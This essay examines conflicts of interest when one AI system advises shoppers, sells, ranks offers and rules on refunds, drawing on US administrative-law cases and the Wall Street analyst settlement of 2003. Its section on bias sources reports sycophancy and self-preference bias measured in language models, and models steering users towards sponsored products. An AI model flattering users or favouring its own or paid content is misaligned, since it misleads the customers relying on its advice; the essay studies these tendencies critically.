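# Separating the roles of adviser, seller and adjudicator in AI systems

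## The four roles and the ways of separating them

Companies that sell to the public now give AI systems work they used to divide among several people. One system can answer a shopper's questions, write the text on the product page, decide which offers appear at the top of the screen and handle the complaint when the purchase goes wrong. Lawyers and regulators have long been wary of some of these combinations. Under the administrative law principle of separation of functions, whoever investigates or argues a case should not also decide it. Financial and competition regulators have rules for firms that both advise and sell, or that run a market and also trade in it. It is still an open question whether such rules should apply to AI systems, and what exactly a company would have to keep separate.

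Products that join the roles are already on sale. In January 2026 Google's cloud business launched Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience. *A new era of agentic commerce is here*, by two of the business's executives (Tharp and Kantak, 2026), describes the product as one platform for shopping and customer service, from a shopper's first search to the resolution of problems after the sale. The platform consists of agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions through other software. These agents can fill a cart and apply discounts, and a business can build others that credit a customer's account, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. A Google speaker quoted by IT Brief Australia said the company took its search, service and sales tools and "mashed all of this together into one single suite". Kroger, Lowe's, Papa Johns and Woolworths use the product, though Tharp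 and Kantak do not say which of them, if any, let it settle refund claims unaided.

### What "one system" can mean

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it has no catalogue, no order history and no way to issue refunds. A company adds these through a wrapper, the software that turns the model into a product. The wrapper includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that users usually can't see. A shop's system prompt might tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's own goods and mention this week's offers. The operator is the company that deploys the finished system to users, whether or not it built the model.

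"One system" may mean one model, one product or one company, and whether two roles are separate can depend on which is meant. The documentation for Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for CX* lists separate components for building service agents, coaching human staff and commerce, with prebuilt agents that run on Gemini models. When Kroger uses the suite, Google is the developer and Kroger is the operator. If Kroger used it to run a shopping agent and a refund agent, they would be two agents in one product, on one family of models, working for one retailer. Two rival shops could also rent the same model. They would be separate companies with separate prompts, but any bias in the model itself would appear in both shops' agents.

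### The roles, and a vacuum cleaner

In an invented example, a shop has an AI assistant on its website. A customer with a small flat and a long-haired dog asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the assistant recommends a cordless one. The assistant also wrote that cleaner's product page, which promises an hour of cleaning on one charge, and the shop earns more on this brand than on the others it stocks. Six weeks later the customer complains that the battery lasts only twenty-five minutes and asks for a refund, and the assistant decides whether she gets one.

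In recommending a cleaner the assistant acts as an adviser. An adviser helps a user decide, and the user's interest is the measure of the advice, even where that interest lies in a cheaper machine or in keeping the old one. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, contrasts this buyer-aligned adviser, who attends to fit, uncertainty and the choice not to buy, with a merchant-aligned seller, who answers objections and moves the buyer towards a next step. (Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, and wants better sales agents; the distinction holds up without that aim.)

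Many human advisers, such as lawyers and investment advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally in the client's interest. Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots currently owe their users no such duty, so a chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user knowing. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the companies behind AI assistants can still have a fiduciary relationship with users, because they design assistants that appear to act for the user and invite reliance over weeks or months. A single question to a chatbot on a shop's website would be a weak case for such a relationship under Lange's test, which considers the assistant's purpose, how much the user confides in it and how long the relationship lasts.

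The seller promotes offers that earn the operator money, including paid placements, and writes the product page. It serves the operator and the brands that pay the operator. This is acceptable as long as the text is true and the customer can tell that she is reading a sales pitch.

A recommender chooses and orders what a user sees. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reprinted in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines a recommender system as one that suggests specific information to users or determines its relative order or prominence, including in search results. The definition doesn't specify whose interest the system serves. An operator can rank vacuum cleaners by how well they suit the customer or by profit margin, and the list may look much the same. The recommender is therefore the hardest of the four roles to define precisely, and a user may take the order for a judgement of merit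 when the operator has sold the top place.

An adjudicator decides a dispute between two parties and should favour neither. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/11/EU* (2013) requires member states to ensure that the people in charge of settling consumer disputes out of court have the necessary expertise and are independent and impartial. The shop's assistant can't easily be independent or impartial, since its operator is one of the two parties.

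### Conflicts of interest

In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, Rodwin reviews legal usage and reserves the term "conflict of interest" for cases where someone has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also has an incentive or a competing loyalty that encourages them to breach it. A buyer who wants a low price and a shop that wants a high one have conflicting interests, but that alone doesn't meet this definition. A physician who both prescribes and dispenses medicine has the incentive, because she earns more from more prescriptions, or from more profitable ones. A physician who enrols her own patient in a drug trial has the competing loyalty, because her duty to produce knowledge can conflict with her duty to treat the patient even if no money is involved. The vacuum cleaner case contains both problems. The higher margin is an incentive against honest advice, and the refund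 claim depends on a promise that the assistant itself wrote.

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on medicine, defines a conflict of interest more broadly, as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. Rodwin objects that other writers have extended this wording to personal beliefs and intellectual commitments, so that every potential source of bias counts as a conflict. A language model that leans towards a certain style of writing has a bias, but on Rodwin's definition it has no conflict of interest, because no incentive or rival loyalty causes the bias, and taking away the shop's commission would not remove it.

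On either definition, the situation itself creates the conflict, even if nobody acts badly. The conflict exists once the shop's assistant gives advice and the shop has a reason to favour one brand, even if the cordless cleaner is the best choice. The National Academies give practical reasons for drawing the line so early. Outsiders can seldom establish a decision-maker's motives. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls. Two cleaners might suit the dog owner about equally well, and she cannot tell whether the shop's profit margin decided which one the assistant recommended.

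Lange takes a stricter view and treats the conflict as a breach of loyalty in itself, whether or not it causes harm. For example, a trustee who invests trust funds in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. Rodwin holds that a conflict is not necessarily misconduct. The example does not quite refute him, because the trustee has already acted on her conflict, but it does show that a good result doesn't prove there was no conflict.

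### Where a bias can come from

Suppose the assistant steers the customer to the wrong cleaner. The cause could be the operator's incentive, an instruction in the system prompt or a disposition of the model. Fixing one of these may leave the others unchanged.

The operator's incentive works through what people at the company choose to stock and measure, and how they configure the software. It can exist for years without changing any of the model's answers. An instruction to the model is more direct. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts suggesting that a travel assistant favour certain airlines, but left the model to decide how far to comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) attributes the power of such a cue to its place in the system prompt, which models give more weight than an ordinary message from the user. An instruction can also remain after the incentive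 behind it has ended. For example, a shop might end its deal with a brand and forget to delete the line that promotes it.

Dispositions are tendencies that a model acquires in training, whatever the operator wants. Lange's example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which arises because human raters reward agreement during training and does not depend on how the developer makes money. Another is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour its own output or its maker's products. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured models' preference for their own output, using eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with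 the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, which controlled for the answer's quality. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this bias. Revealing the models' names reduced it by only about a tenth of a place.

That study concerns medical answers rather than refund claims. An older experiment is closer to the shop example. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which to choose. GPT-4 picked the product with GPT-4's text in 88 per cent of valid comparisons under one of the two prompts used to generate the ads. Human research assistants, choosing blind, preferred GPT-4's text 28 per cent of the time. The human sample was small and the models are long out of date, but newer work points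 to a related weakness. In an exploratory test in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), all five models favoured sales copy over a neutral description when choosing which software tool to use. An assistant that wrote the vacuum cleaner's page might therefore favour that page later, even without a commission or an instruction to do so.

Researchers can separate these causes by varying one and holding the others constant. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that they would not mistake a model's bias toward a particular airline for compliance with the prompt.

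### Remedies, from weaker to stronger

Disclosure changes the existing arrangement the least. The shop keeps its margin and its assistant, but tells the customer that it earns more on this brand. Rodwin explains that a customer who knows this can leave, insist that the conflict end or take precautions, and that a court or supervisor knows what to examine. Disclosure is less useful if the customer has nowhere else to go.

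Conduct rules govern how a company behaves while it holds both roles. A typical one is equal treatment, which requires a platform to rank its own products by the same criteria as its rivals'. It forbids self-preferencing, a company's practice of treating its own products better than rival products on the same platform. This is different from self-preference bias, which is a property of a model. Conduct rules can be enforced only if someone notices a breach, which is difficult in conversation. As *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) observes, an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards commercially favoured actions.

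An information barrier keeps information held in one role from reaching another. British financial regulation uses the older name "Chinese wall", which the FCA's *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* defines as an arrangement for withholding information held in one part of a business from the clients of another part, or for not using it on their behalf. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and monitored. Official notes on the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000) mention procedures, systems, management and physical separation as ways to create one. In the invented shop, the software that rules on refunds would never receive the margin figures, though the shop would still own it.

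Functional separation keeps two roles in one organisation but gives them to different people or systems, with separate pay, reporting lines and information. Lange proposes that AI developers make separate teams responsible for engagement figures and for design choices that affect users, but doubts that this will work as well as functional separation does elsewhere. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas the developer of a commercial assistant may be training the model directly to raise the engagement figure.

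Under structural separation, different companies or owners must hold the two roles. This removes a conflict that milder measures only contain, but it also loses the benefits of combining the roles. Rodwin notes that the law lets certain broker-dealers combine roles because they create markets, a service that a ban would end. Lange draws a sequence of steps from fiduciary law: eliminate the conflict if possible, neutralise it if not, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

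Outside review is somewhat separate from this scale, because it can be combined with any of the other remedies. The same party still makes the first decision, but an independent body can then review it. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that under the Digital Services Act users can take a dispute over an online platform's decision to a certified body, including a complaint that the platform's internal system has not resolved. The body must be independent of platforms, including financially. According to the European Commission, the body cannot impose a binding settlement, so the platform may decline to follow its decision.

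The European Commission has recommended that online marketplaces follow the standards of the 2013 directive in the dispute procedures they run themselves. Both the recommendation and the directive apply the requirements of expertise, independence and impartiality to the "natural persons" in charge. To meet these requirements, a shop that lets a language model rule on refunds would first have to identify the person in charge.

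## US agencies that investigate, prosecute and judge

The maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause is much older than the United States. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), Chief Justice Taft reviewed English precedents and found that a judge's slightest financial interest made a decision voidable, meaning the losing side could have it set aside. English courts applied this rule strictly. Two justices of the peace could order a pauper's removal from a parish, but not if one of them lived there, because residents paid for poor relief and the removal would save him a little money.

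By that standard, the vacuum cleaner shop's assistant should not rule on refunds that its own operator would have to pay. But Congress designed many US federal agencies to combine roles in much the same way. It created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the 1929 stock market crash. Both can investigate a company, charge it and decide whether the charge is true. *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, on OpenJurist, describes an FTC case. A lawyer employed by the Commission presents evidence for its complaint to a judge whom the Commission has named. The Commission itself then makes the final decision on whether the company did what the Commission accused it of.

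In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress chose functional separation within each agency rather than splitting such agencies in two. Four years later, in a deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the Act's purpose as reducing the evils of combining prosecution and adjudication. At the time, the same immigration inspector could question the foreigner, cross-examine his witnesses, present the government's evidence, add a charge midway through the proceeding, and then draft the findings and the order.

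### Section 554(d), step by step

The main rules are in 5 U.S.C. 554(d), which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. They apply when another statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing, so they do not cover the many decisions that agencies make informally.

The employee who presides over the hearing and takes the evidence, usually an administrative law judge, must also write the initial or recommended decision, unless she becomes unavailable to the agency. A company therefore normally gets its first decision from the official who heard the witnesses.

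The presiding employee may not consult anyone, inside or outside the agency, about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. This rule covers only facts, so she can ask an uninvolved agency lawyer what a regulation means. She also may not report to or take direction from anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. The head of enforcement, for example, can't set her targets or write her appraisal.

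Someone who has investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise those who do. This restriction also covers the agency's own review of the decision. She may still appear as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings, where the accused company can hear and answer her. Some agencies have gone further. *Separation of functions*, an energy rule on civil penalties in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), also excludes anyone who will be responsible for investigating or prosecuting the matter in future.

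Section 554(d) doesn't apply to applications for a first licence or to proceedings about the rates, facilities and practices of public utilities and carriers. Such cases may involve no accusation of wrongdoing. Shulman's *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* therefore treats accusatory and non-accusatory licensing cases separately.

The most important exemption covers the agency itself and the members of its governing body. FTC commissioners may vote to bring a complaint and later vote on whether the evidence supports it. A treatise by Kenneth Davis, which the Supreme Court has quoted, compares agency heads who approve a complaint to a judge who rules on a motion to dismiss. Both decide only whether there is a case to answer. The comparison somewhat overstates the commissioners' neutrality, since a judge does not choose whom to sue or run the office that brings the suit.

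Some thought the Act did not go far enough. *Agency Separation of Functions*, a 1970s paper on a bill to revise these safeguards, records that Congress had been considering changes for over a decade. The American Bar Association had also called for legislation in 1970, after a study of more than fourteen years. The statute still exempts agency heads.

### Judges with money at stake

Congress can amend the Act, but the amended Act must still meet the Constitution's minimum requirements. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. The Supreme Court has held that due process includes an impartial judge.

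*Tumey* arose in North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, during Prohibition. Ohio let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in the county, which here included the city of Cincinnati. Mayor Pugh, sitting without a jury, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. He earned $696.35 from such costs in less than eight months of 1923, on top of his salary. The village and the state split the fines, and the prosecutor took a tenth of each fine out of the village's share. When a majority of village voters signed a petition against the arrangement, the mayor answered that he would carry on the "Liquor Court" if the village needed the money.

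The Supreme Court overturned the conviction without deciding whether the $12 had swayed the mayor. Taft accepted that some mayors would ignore such a sum, but held that a procedure violates due process if it could tempt an average person in the judge's seat to convict on too little evidence or to favour the state. A separate reason for overturning the conviction was that the mayor was responsible for the village's finances and could use the court to improve them.

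That second reason was enough by itself in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case about another Ohio mayor, who had fined a motorist $50 for each of two traffic offences. This mayor received no share of the fines, but his court brought in 37 to 51 per cent of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968, and the village had once hired a management consultant when new legislation threatened that income. The village argued that the motorist could have had a new trial in a higher court. Justice Brennan replied that the motorist was entitled to a neutral judge in the first instance, and that nothing suggested the possibility of reversal would weaken the mayor's incentive to convict. Two dissenters objected that the majority must be assuming that mayors would break their oaths always, or often enough to justify a blanket rule.

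A more distant interest does not disqualify a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia. Fines from his court went into the general fund that paid his salary, but his salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. He was also only one of five city commissioners, who shared the executive work with a city manager.

### Accusers who go on to judge

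*In re Murchison* (1955), a U.S. Supreme Court case that did not concern a judge's financial interest, arose in Michigan, where a judge could act as a one-man grand jury and question witnesses in secret about suspected crimes. One such judge, investigating gambling and police bribery in Detroit, decided that a policeman, Murchison, had lied to him. Another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, tried them himself in open court and convicted them.

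Justice Black, for the majority, thought that a judge who had helped to accuse someone could not be wholly disinterested in whether that person was convicted. In finding White guilty, the judge had remarked that the record did not show White's "almost insolent" attitude. Black was also troubled that White's lawyer had no effective way to cross-examine the judge about this impression, which he had formed in a secret session with no member of the public there to contradict it. Three dissenters pointed out that judges routinely punish contempt they have witnessed in open court, and that a transcript of the secret testimony existed. But the transcript would not have helped White much in disputing the judge's account of his manner.

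A broad reading of *Murchison* would have made many agencies unlawful, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading twenty years later in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising doctors, was investigating Duane Larkin, who ran an abortion clinic in Milwaukee. The board suspected that he had practised under a false name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions. It heard witnesses in closed session, then called a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped that hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision.

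In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the Supreme Court held that combining investigation with adjudication does not violate due process "without more". A challenger must overcome a presumption that adjudicators are honest and show that, given human psychology, the risk of prejudgment is too high in the circumstances. Justice White noted that a judge can sign an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial, because finding probable cause is a lesser step than finding guilt. Larkin's lawyer had also attended the medical board's closed sessions, so he knew what the board had heard. In the earlier *Cement Institute* case, the Court let FTC commissioners judge a pricing system that some of them had already called illegal, because the companies could present evidence to change their minds.

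*Withrow* places two limits on agencies that both investigate and judge. A serious due process problem would arise if the board's first view of the facts ruled out a fair hearing later. And where the law requires review of a decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct it.

Hearing officers at California's Department of Motor Vehicles argued the department's case for revoking a driver's licence and then decided it. According to the law firm Severson's summary of a ruling on this practice, one agency may hold both roles, but giving them to the same person violates due process.

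One person may also hold both roles in different jobs. Ronald Castille was district attorney of Philadelphia when one of his prosecutors asked permission to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for a 1984 murder. Castille wrote "Approved to proceed on the death penalty" on her memorandum. Almost three decades later, a lower court found that the prosecutor had suppressed evidence, and the case went to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. Castille, by then its chief justice, refused to step aside and joined his colleagues in reinstating the death sentence.

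In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Castille's participation as a judge violated due process. A judge must not sit in a case if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor" in a critical decision about the defendant. Pennsylvania argued that Castille's involvement as a prosecutor had lasted only as long as it takes to read a page and a half. The majority replied that he had spoken of sending 45 people to death row while campaigning to become a judge. The Court also held that it didn't matter whether his vote had decided the case, because judges on a panel exchange arguments and nobody can measure how much one of them influenced the others.

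The Court has never combined these cases into a single formula, but three factors recur in its reasoning: a stake in the result, an earlier commitment to one side, and access to evidence that the parties could not test. An analysis of *Williams* by SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, lists similar factors: personal interest, attachment to a previous position and private knowledge of the case. A direct financial stake is normally enough to disqualify a judge. Whether an earlier commitment disqualifies someone depends on what they did, which is why the Wisconsin doctors could continue and Castille could not. Evidence from outside the hearing is a smaller problem if the parties learn of it in time to respond.

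### Whether the combination is worth keeping

Agencies combine these powers partly for expertise. Practising doctors are better placed than most judges to recognise medical misconduct. A commission that both selects and decides cases can develop one consistent reading of a vague phrase such as "unfair" trade practice, where separate courts might produce several. Separating the roles would also cost more. In the US disability benefits system, an examiner gathers the facts of a claim and then rules on it. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1971, saying that the objection to combining the two roles would bring down too many procedures that were working well. The combination is less troubling there than in an enforcement case, though, because an examiner who collects medical records is not trying to win.

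Since 2010 the SEC has been able to seek civil penalties before its own judges from people it previously had to sue for them in federal court. In 2013 it charged George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, with fraud, and its in-house process ended in a $300,000 penalty. A court could review the outcome but had to accept the agency's findings of fact if enough evidence in the record supported them.

Justice Gorsuch argued against this system in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). According to a study he cited, the SEC won about 90 per cent of its contested in-house cases and 69 per cent of its cases in court. The gap is hard to interpret, because the SEC chose where to bring each case and may have kept the easier ones in-house. An incident during Jarkesy's appeal to the commissioners is more telling. Staff in the enforcement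 division, including a supervisor in the office prosecuting him, opened confidential memos that the commissioners' advisers had written about the appeal, even though the two roles were formally separate.

The Court ruled 6–3 for Jarkesy. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the dissenters would let Congress "concentrate the roles of prosecutor, judge, and jury" in the executive branch, and that greater efficiency could not justify taking away a jury trial. But the decision rests on the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in certain civil cases, and it applies to penalties for securities fraud. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the opinion narrow, and SCOTUSblog notes that it did not call every agency adjudication into question. The Court therefore left open whether agency heads may approve charges and then judge them. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*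 argues that *Williams* casts doubt on this practice, although *Withrow* expressly approved it.

In June 2026 the Court declined to extend *Jarkesy* to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court found the FCC's system of fines lawful (Birle, *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*, 2026) by a vote of 8 to 1 (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026). The FCC reaches its decision without a jury, but the government must then prove its case from the beginning to a jury before it can collect any money.

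This is somewhat hard to reconcile with *Ward*, where the Supreme Court ruled against the mayor's court even though the motorist could get a new trial. But the FCC case concerns the right to a jury, while *Ward* concerns the right to an impartial judge. The motorist's conviction also stood unless he challenged it, whereas the FCC cannot collect its penalty unless the government goes to court and wins.

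### What carries over to a company's AI system

Due process binds governments, so a state that used a language model to revoke driving licences would have to meet the requirements in these cases. A shop that refuses a refund violates nobody's constitutional rights, even if its assistant is biased. The customer has to rely on her contract, on consumer law and, in some disputes, on the independence rules for private arbitrators and platform complaint bodies. Even when it uses software to answer her demand, the shop is still a party to the sale rather than a court.

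The reasoning in these cases is still useful for designing such a system. The mayor of Monroeville had a conflict because he was responsible for the village's budget, even though he gained nothing personally. A refund assistant could have a similar conflict even though it earns no salary. An operator could move closer to the Xenia arrangement by giving the assistant no target for refusing claims and having people whose pay doesn't depend on sales configure it. Applied to the assistant, section 554(d)'s rule on supervision means that the sales team should not be able to edit its system prompt.

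The rule about untested evidence may be the easiest to copy. A refund assistant might see a customer's fraud score, a list of her past complaints or a note that she was rude in an earlier chat. The note resembles what the Michigan judge remembered about White. The operator can either show the customer this material and let her respond, or keep it from the assistant.

The concern about earlier commitment is harder to apply to AI. Castille might have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but a fresh copy of a model with no record of writing the product page has no past decision to defend. It could still favour the page because of the self-preference bias that Ansari and colleagues measured. Administrative law has no ready answer to whether two agents running on one model count as one official or two. The ruling on the Department of Motor Vehicles depends on that distinction, but the court could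 take for granted what counted as an individual.

The presumption of honesty should not extend to AI models. The Supreme Court gives the doctors on Wisconsin's medical board the benefit of the doubt because it assumes they are people of conscience and intellectual discipline, and that assumption has not been justified for models. However, an operator can test a model in a way that no court can test a judge, by running the same complaint a thousand times, with and without the shop's profit margin included, and counting how often the decision changes.

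An operator that offers an appeal should send it to a different decision-maker, as *Withrow* requires where the law provides for review. Even then, the customer is in the motorist's position, not AT&T's, because the shop already has her money and she must take the next step. She may well give up after the first refusal if only the price of a vacuum cleaner is at stake.

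## Investment banks that published advice on the shares they sold

The best-documented case of advisers who also sell comes from Wall Street around the year 2000. Investment banks earn fees by helping companies raise money, for example by selling a company's shares to the public for the first time. The same banks employed analysts who published reports telling investors which shares to buy. Investors read the reports to learn whether a share was worth its price, but the bank had an interest in winning more fees from the company that issued it.

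### What the analysts wrote and how the banks paid them

Jack Grubman was a telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, a Citigroup-owned bank that rated shares from 1 (Buy) to 5 (Sell). On 21 February 2001 his team repeated its Buy rating on Focal Communications, a network company that had never made a profit, and kept a target price of $30 when the shares traded at $15.50. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against the bank, he wrote the same day that the rating should be a 4 and called Focal a "pig". Salomon had run Focal's first public share sale and earned about $11.8 million in fees from the company.

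Henry Blodget, who covered internet companies at Merrill Lynch, was just as blunt in private. The SEC's *Complaint* against him quotes an October 2000 email in which he called InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while Merrill gave it its highest rating. In January 2001 he began covering GoTo.com, whose European subsidiary had hired Merrill to place shares. When a client asked what was interesting about GoTo apart from the banking fees, Blodget replied "nothin". Both banks and both analysts later settled without admitting or denying the charges.

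Research itself made little money for Salomon, but investment banking brought in about $3.9 billion in 2001, a quarter of the firm's revenue. The bank therefore paid analysts to help the bankers. Most of an analyst's pay came from a bonus, which depended heavily on how much banking revenue the firm credited to the analyst. Bankers also scored the analysts every year. In 2000 they ranked Grubman first, while the brokers who served ordinary customers ranked him last. Salomon paid him more than $20 million for that year.

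Bankers sometimes intervened directly in ratings. After a telecoms company went bankrupt in April 2001, Grubman told colleagues that six others had to be downgraded from Buy. The head of investment banking told him that downgrades would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman kept all six at Buy for at least two more months, and two of them until November.

Merrill already had an information barrier. With narrow exceptions, its policy manual forbade analysts to tell bankers or the company concerned about a rating before publishing it. Blodget's team told both about its planned rating for GoTo anyway. The analysts had an incentive to share ratings early because banking business counted towards their pay.

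One of Grubman's conflicts involved Citigroup's co-chief executive, who sat on AT&T's board. The executive asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at AT&T. Grubman was meanwhile asking for the executive's help in getting his children into a selective preschool. Grubman raised AT&T's rating to Buy and later said privately that he had done it for the school places. A rule that only kept analysts away from bankers would not have covered this conflict, because it did not start with the bankers.

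### The settlement of 2003

In April 2003 ten firms settled with the SEC, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer and other regulators. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) puts the total at $1,387.5 million, made up of $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in disgorgement (the repayment of improper gains), $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon paid the most, $400 million, which was about half of what it had earned in three years from the telecoms companies Grubman covered. Deutsche Bank Securities and Thomas Weisel Partners settled on much the same terms in 2004.

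The settlement left research and banking inside the same companies, so it imposed functional rather than structural separation. An SEC fact sheet lists the terms. Firms could not base analysts' pay, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions. Pay had to depend in significant part on the accuracy and quality of the research, and firms had to document their pay decisions. They also had to give research and banking separate offices, reporting lines, budgets, and legal and compliance staff. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies the analysts covered.

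The firms also had to build firewalls between their research and investment banking departments. Analysts could communicate with bankers only to act as "gatekeepers", for instance by giving their view of a proposed deal. Analysts could no longer help to win banking clients or promote share sales to investors. For five years, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent companies, chosen by a consultant who did not answer to the bank. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets, which let readers check how good the advice had been.

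In *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, Donaldson (2003) told the Senate that these reforms were arguably more significant than the money. He chaired the SEC at the time, so he was judging his own agency's work, but later studies provide a partial check on his claim.

### Recommendations before and after

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed ten studies of the settlement and of rules that the industry's self-regulatory bodies adopted at about the same time. One study found that analysts at banks and brokers had at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation. By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. The settlement cannot explain most of this fall, which began in mid-2000, almost two years before the first of the new rules. Share prices were also collapsing, which gave even honest analysts reason to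 issue fewer buy recommendations.

A better test compares analysts whose employer has banking business with a company to analysts whose employer does not. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms, analysts with these ties were no longer more likely to issue optimistic ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

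In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Larocque and two colleagues found that analysts' bias in favour of their banks' clients fell by as much as 81 per cent at the twelve banks in the settlement, but stayed strong at other banks, which were subject only to the industry-wide rules. They studied recommendations from 1998 to 2009 and measured how far each one was from the median of all analysts covering the same share. They counted a bank as tied to a company if it had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger, whereas most earlier studies had looked mainly at share sales.

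Larocque attributes the difference to the investigation and punishment of the twelve, which raised the expected penalty for biased research. But the twelve also had to accept stricter separation than their competitors, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The bias that remained at the twelve seems to have come from analysts hired before the settlement, while their replacements showed none. An operator might see a similar delay if it trained a model to increase sales and then changed the incentives without retraining it.

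International evidence also suggests that the US reforms helped somewhat. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared US analysts with analysts abroad around merger announcements. It found that optimism among analysts with banking ties fell more in the US over a 180-day window, but its results for the 90 days before an announcement were mixed.

One drawback of the reforms was that recommendations became less informative overall. Kadan and colleagues found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had also replaced their five-point scales with three-point ones, which convey less even when the analyst is honest. Analysts later recovered some of the lost detail by naming "top picks" among their Buys. In *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, Birru, Gokkaya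 and colleagues calculated that a portfolio of these picks earned an abnormal return (one beyond what its risk would predict) of 17.6 per cent a year. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that recommendations improved for institutions but that retail investors fared differently.

### The end of the undertakings

The firms no longer have to follow the settlement's terms. The duty to supply independent research expired for most of them in July 2009, and a court removed or changed other terms in 2010. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that on 5 December 2025 the agency agreed to end the remaining terms, subject to court approval. The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*.

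Cook heads FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 2241 has covered the same conflicts since 2015 and applies to the firms from the settlement and more than 250 others. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Unlike the settlement, it doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation between an analyst and a banker. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the loss of this safeguard. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement firms still broke the rules on soliciting business before a share sale proposed in 2014.

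Larocque found that industry-wide rules had little effect, which is a reason to worry about relying on such a rule now. But her data end six years before Rule 2241, which is stricter than the rules she studied. Lofchie, in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, would loosen the remaining rules on how analysts are paid and which companies they cover, because he thinks these rules discourage banks from producing research at all. Coverage has been shrinking, especially for smaller companies, though Cook says this has several causes.

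### How a known bias makes advice vaguer

Biased advice can do damage even if it deceives nobody. By January 2001, none of Salomon's 1,179 stock ratings was a Sell and only one was an Underperform. One of its research managers explained that a neutral rating effectively meant customers should not hold the share. Readers who knew this were not deceived, but the five-point scale gave them fewer than five usable ratings, and a Buy could mean almost anything from fair to excellent.

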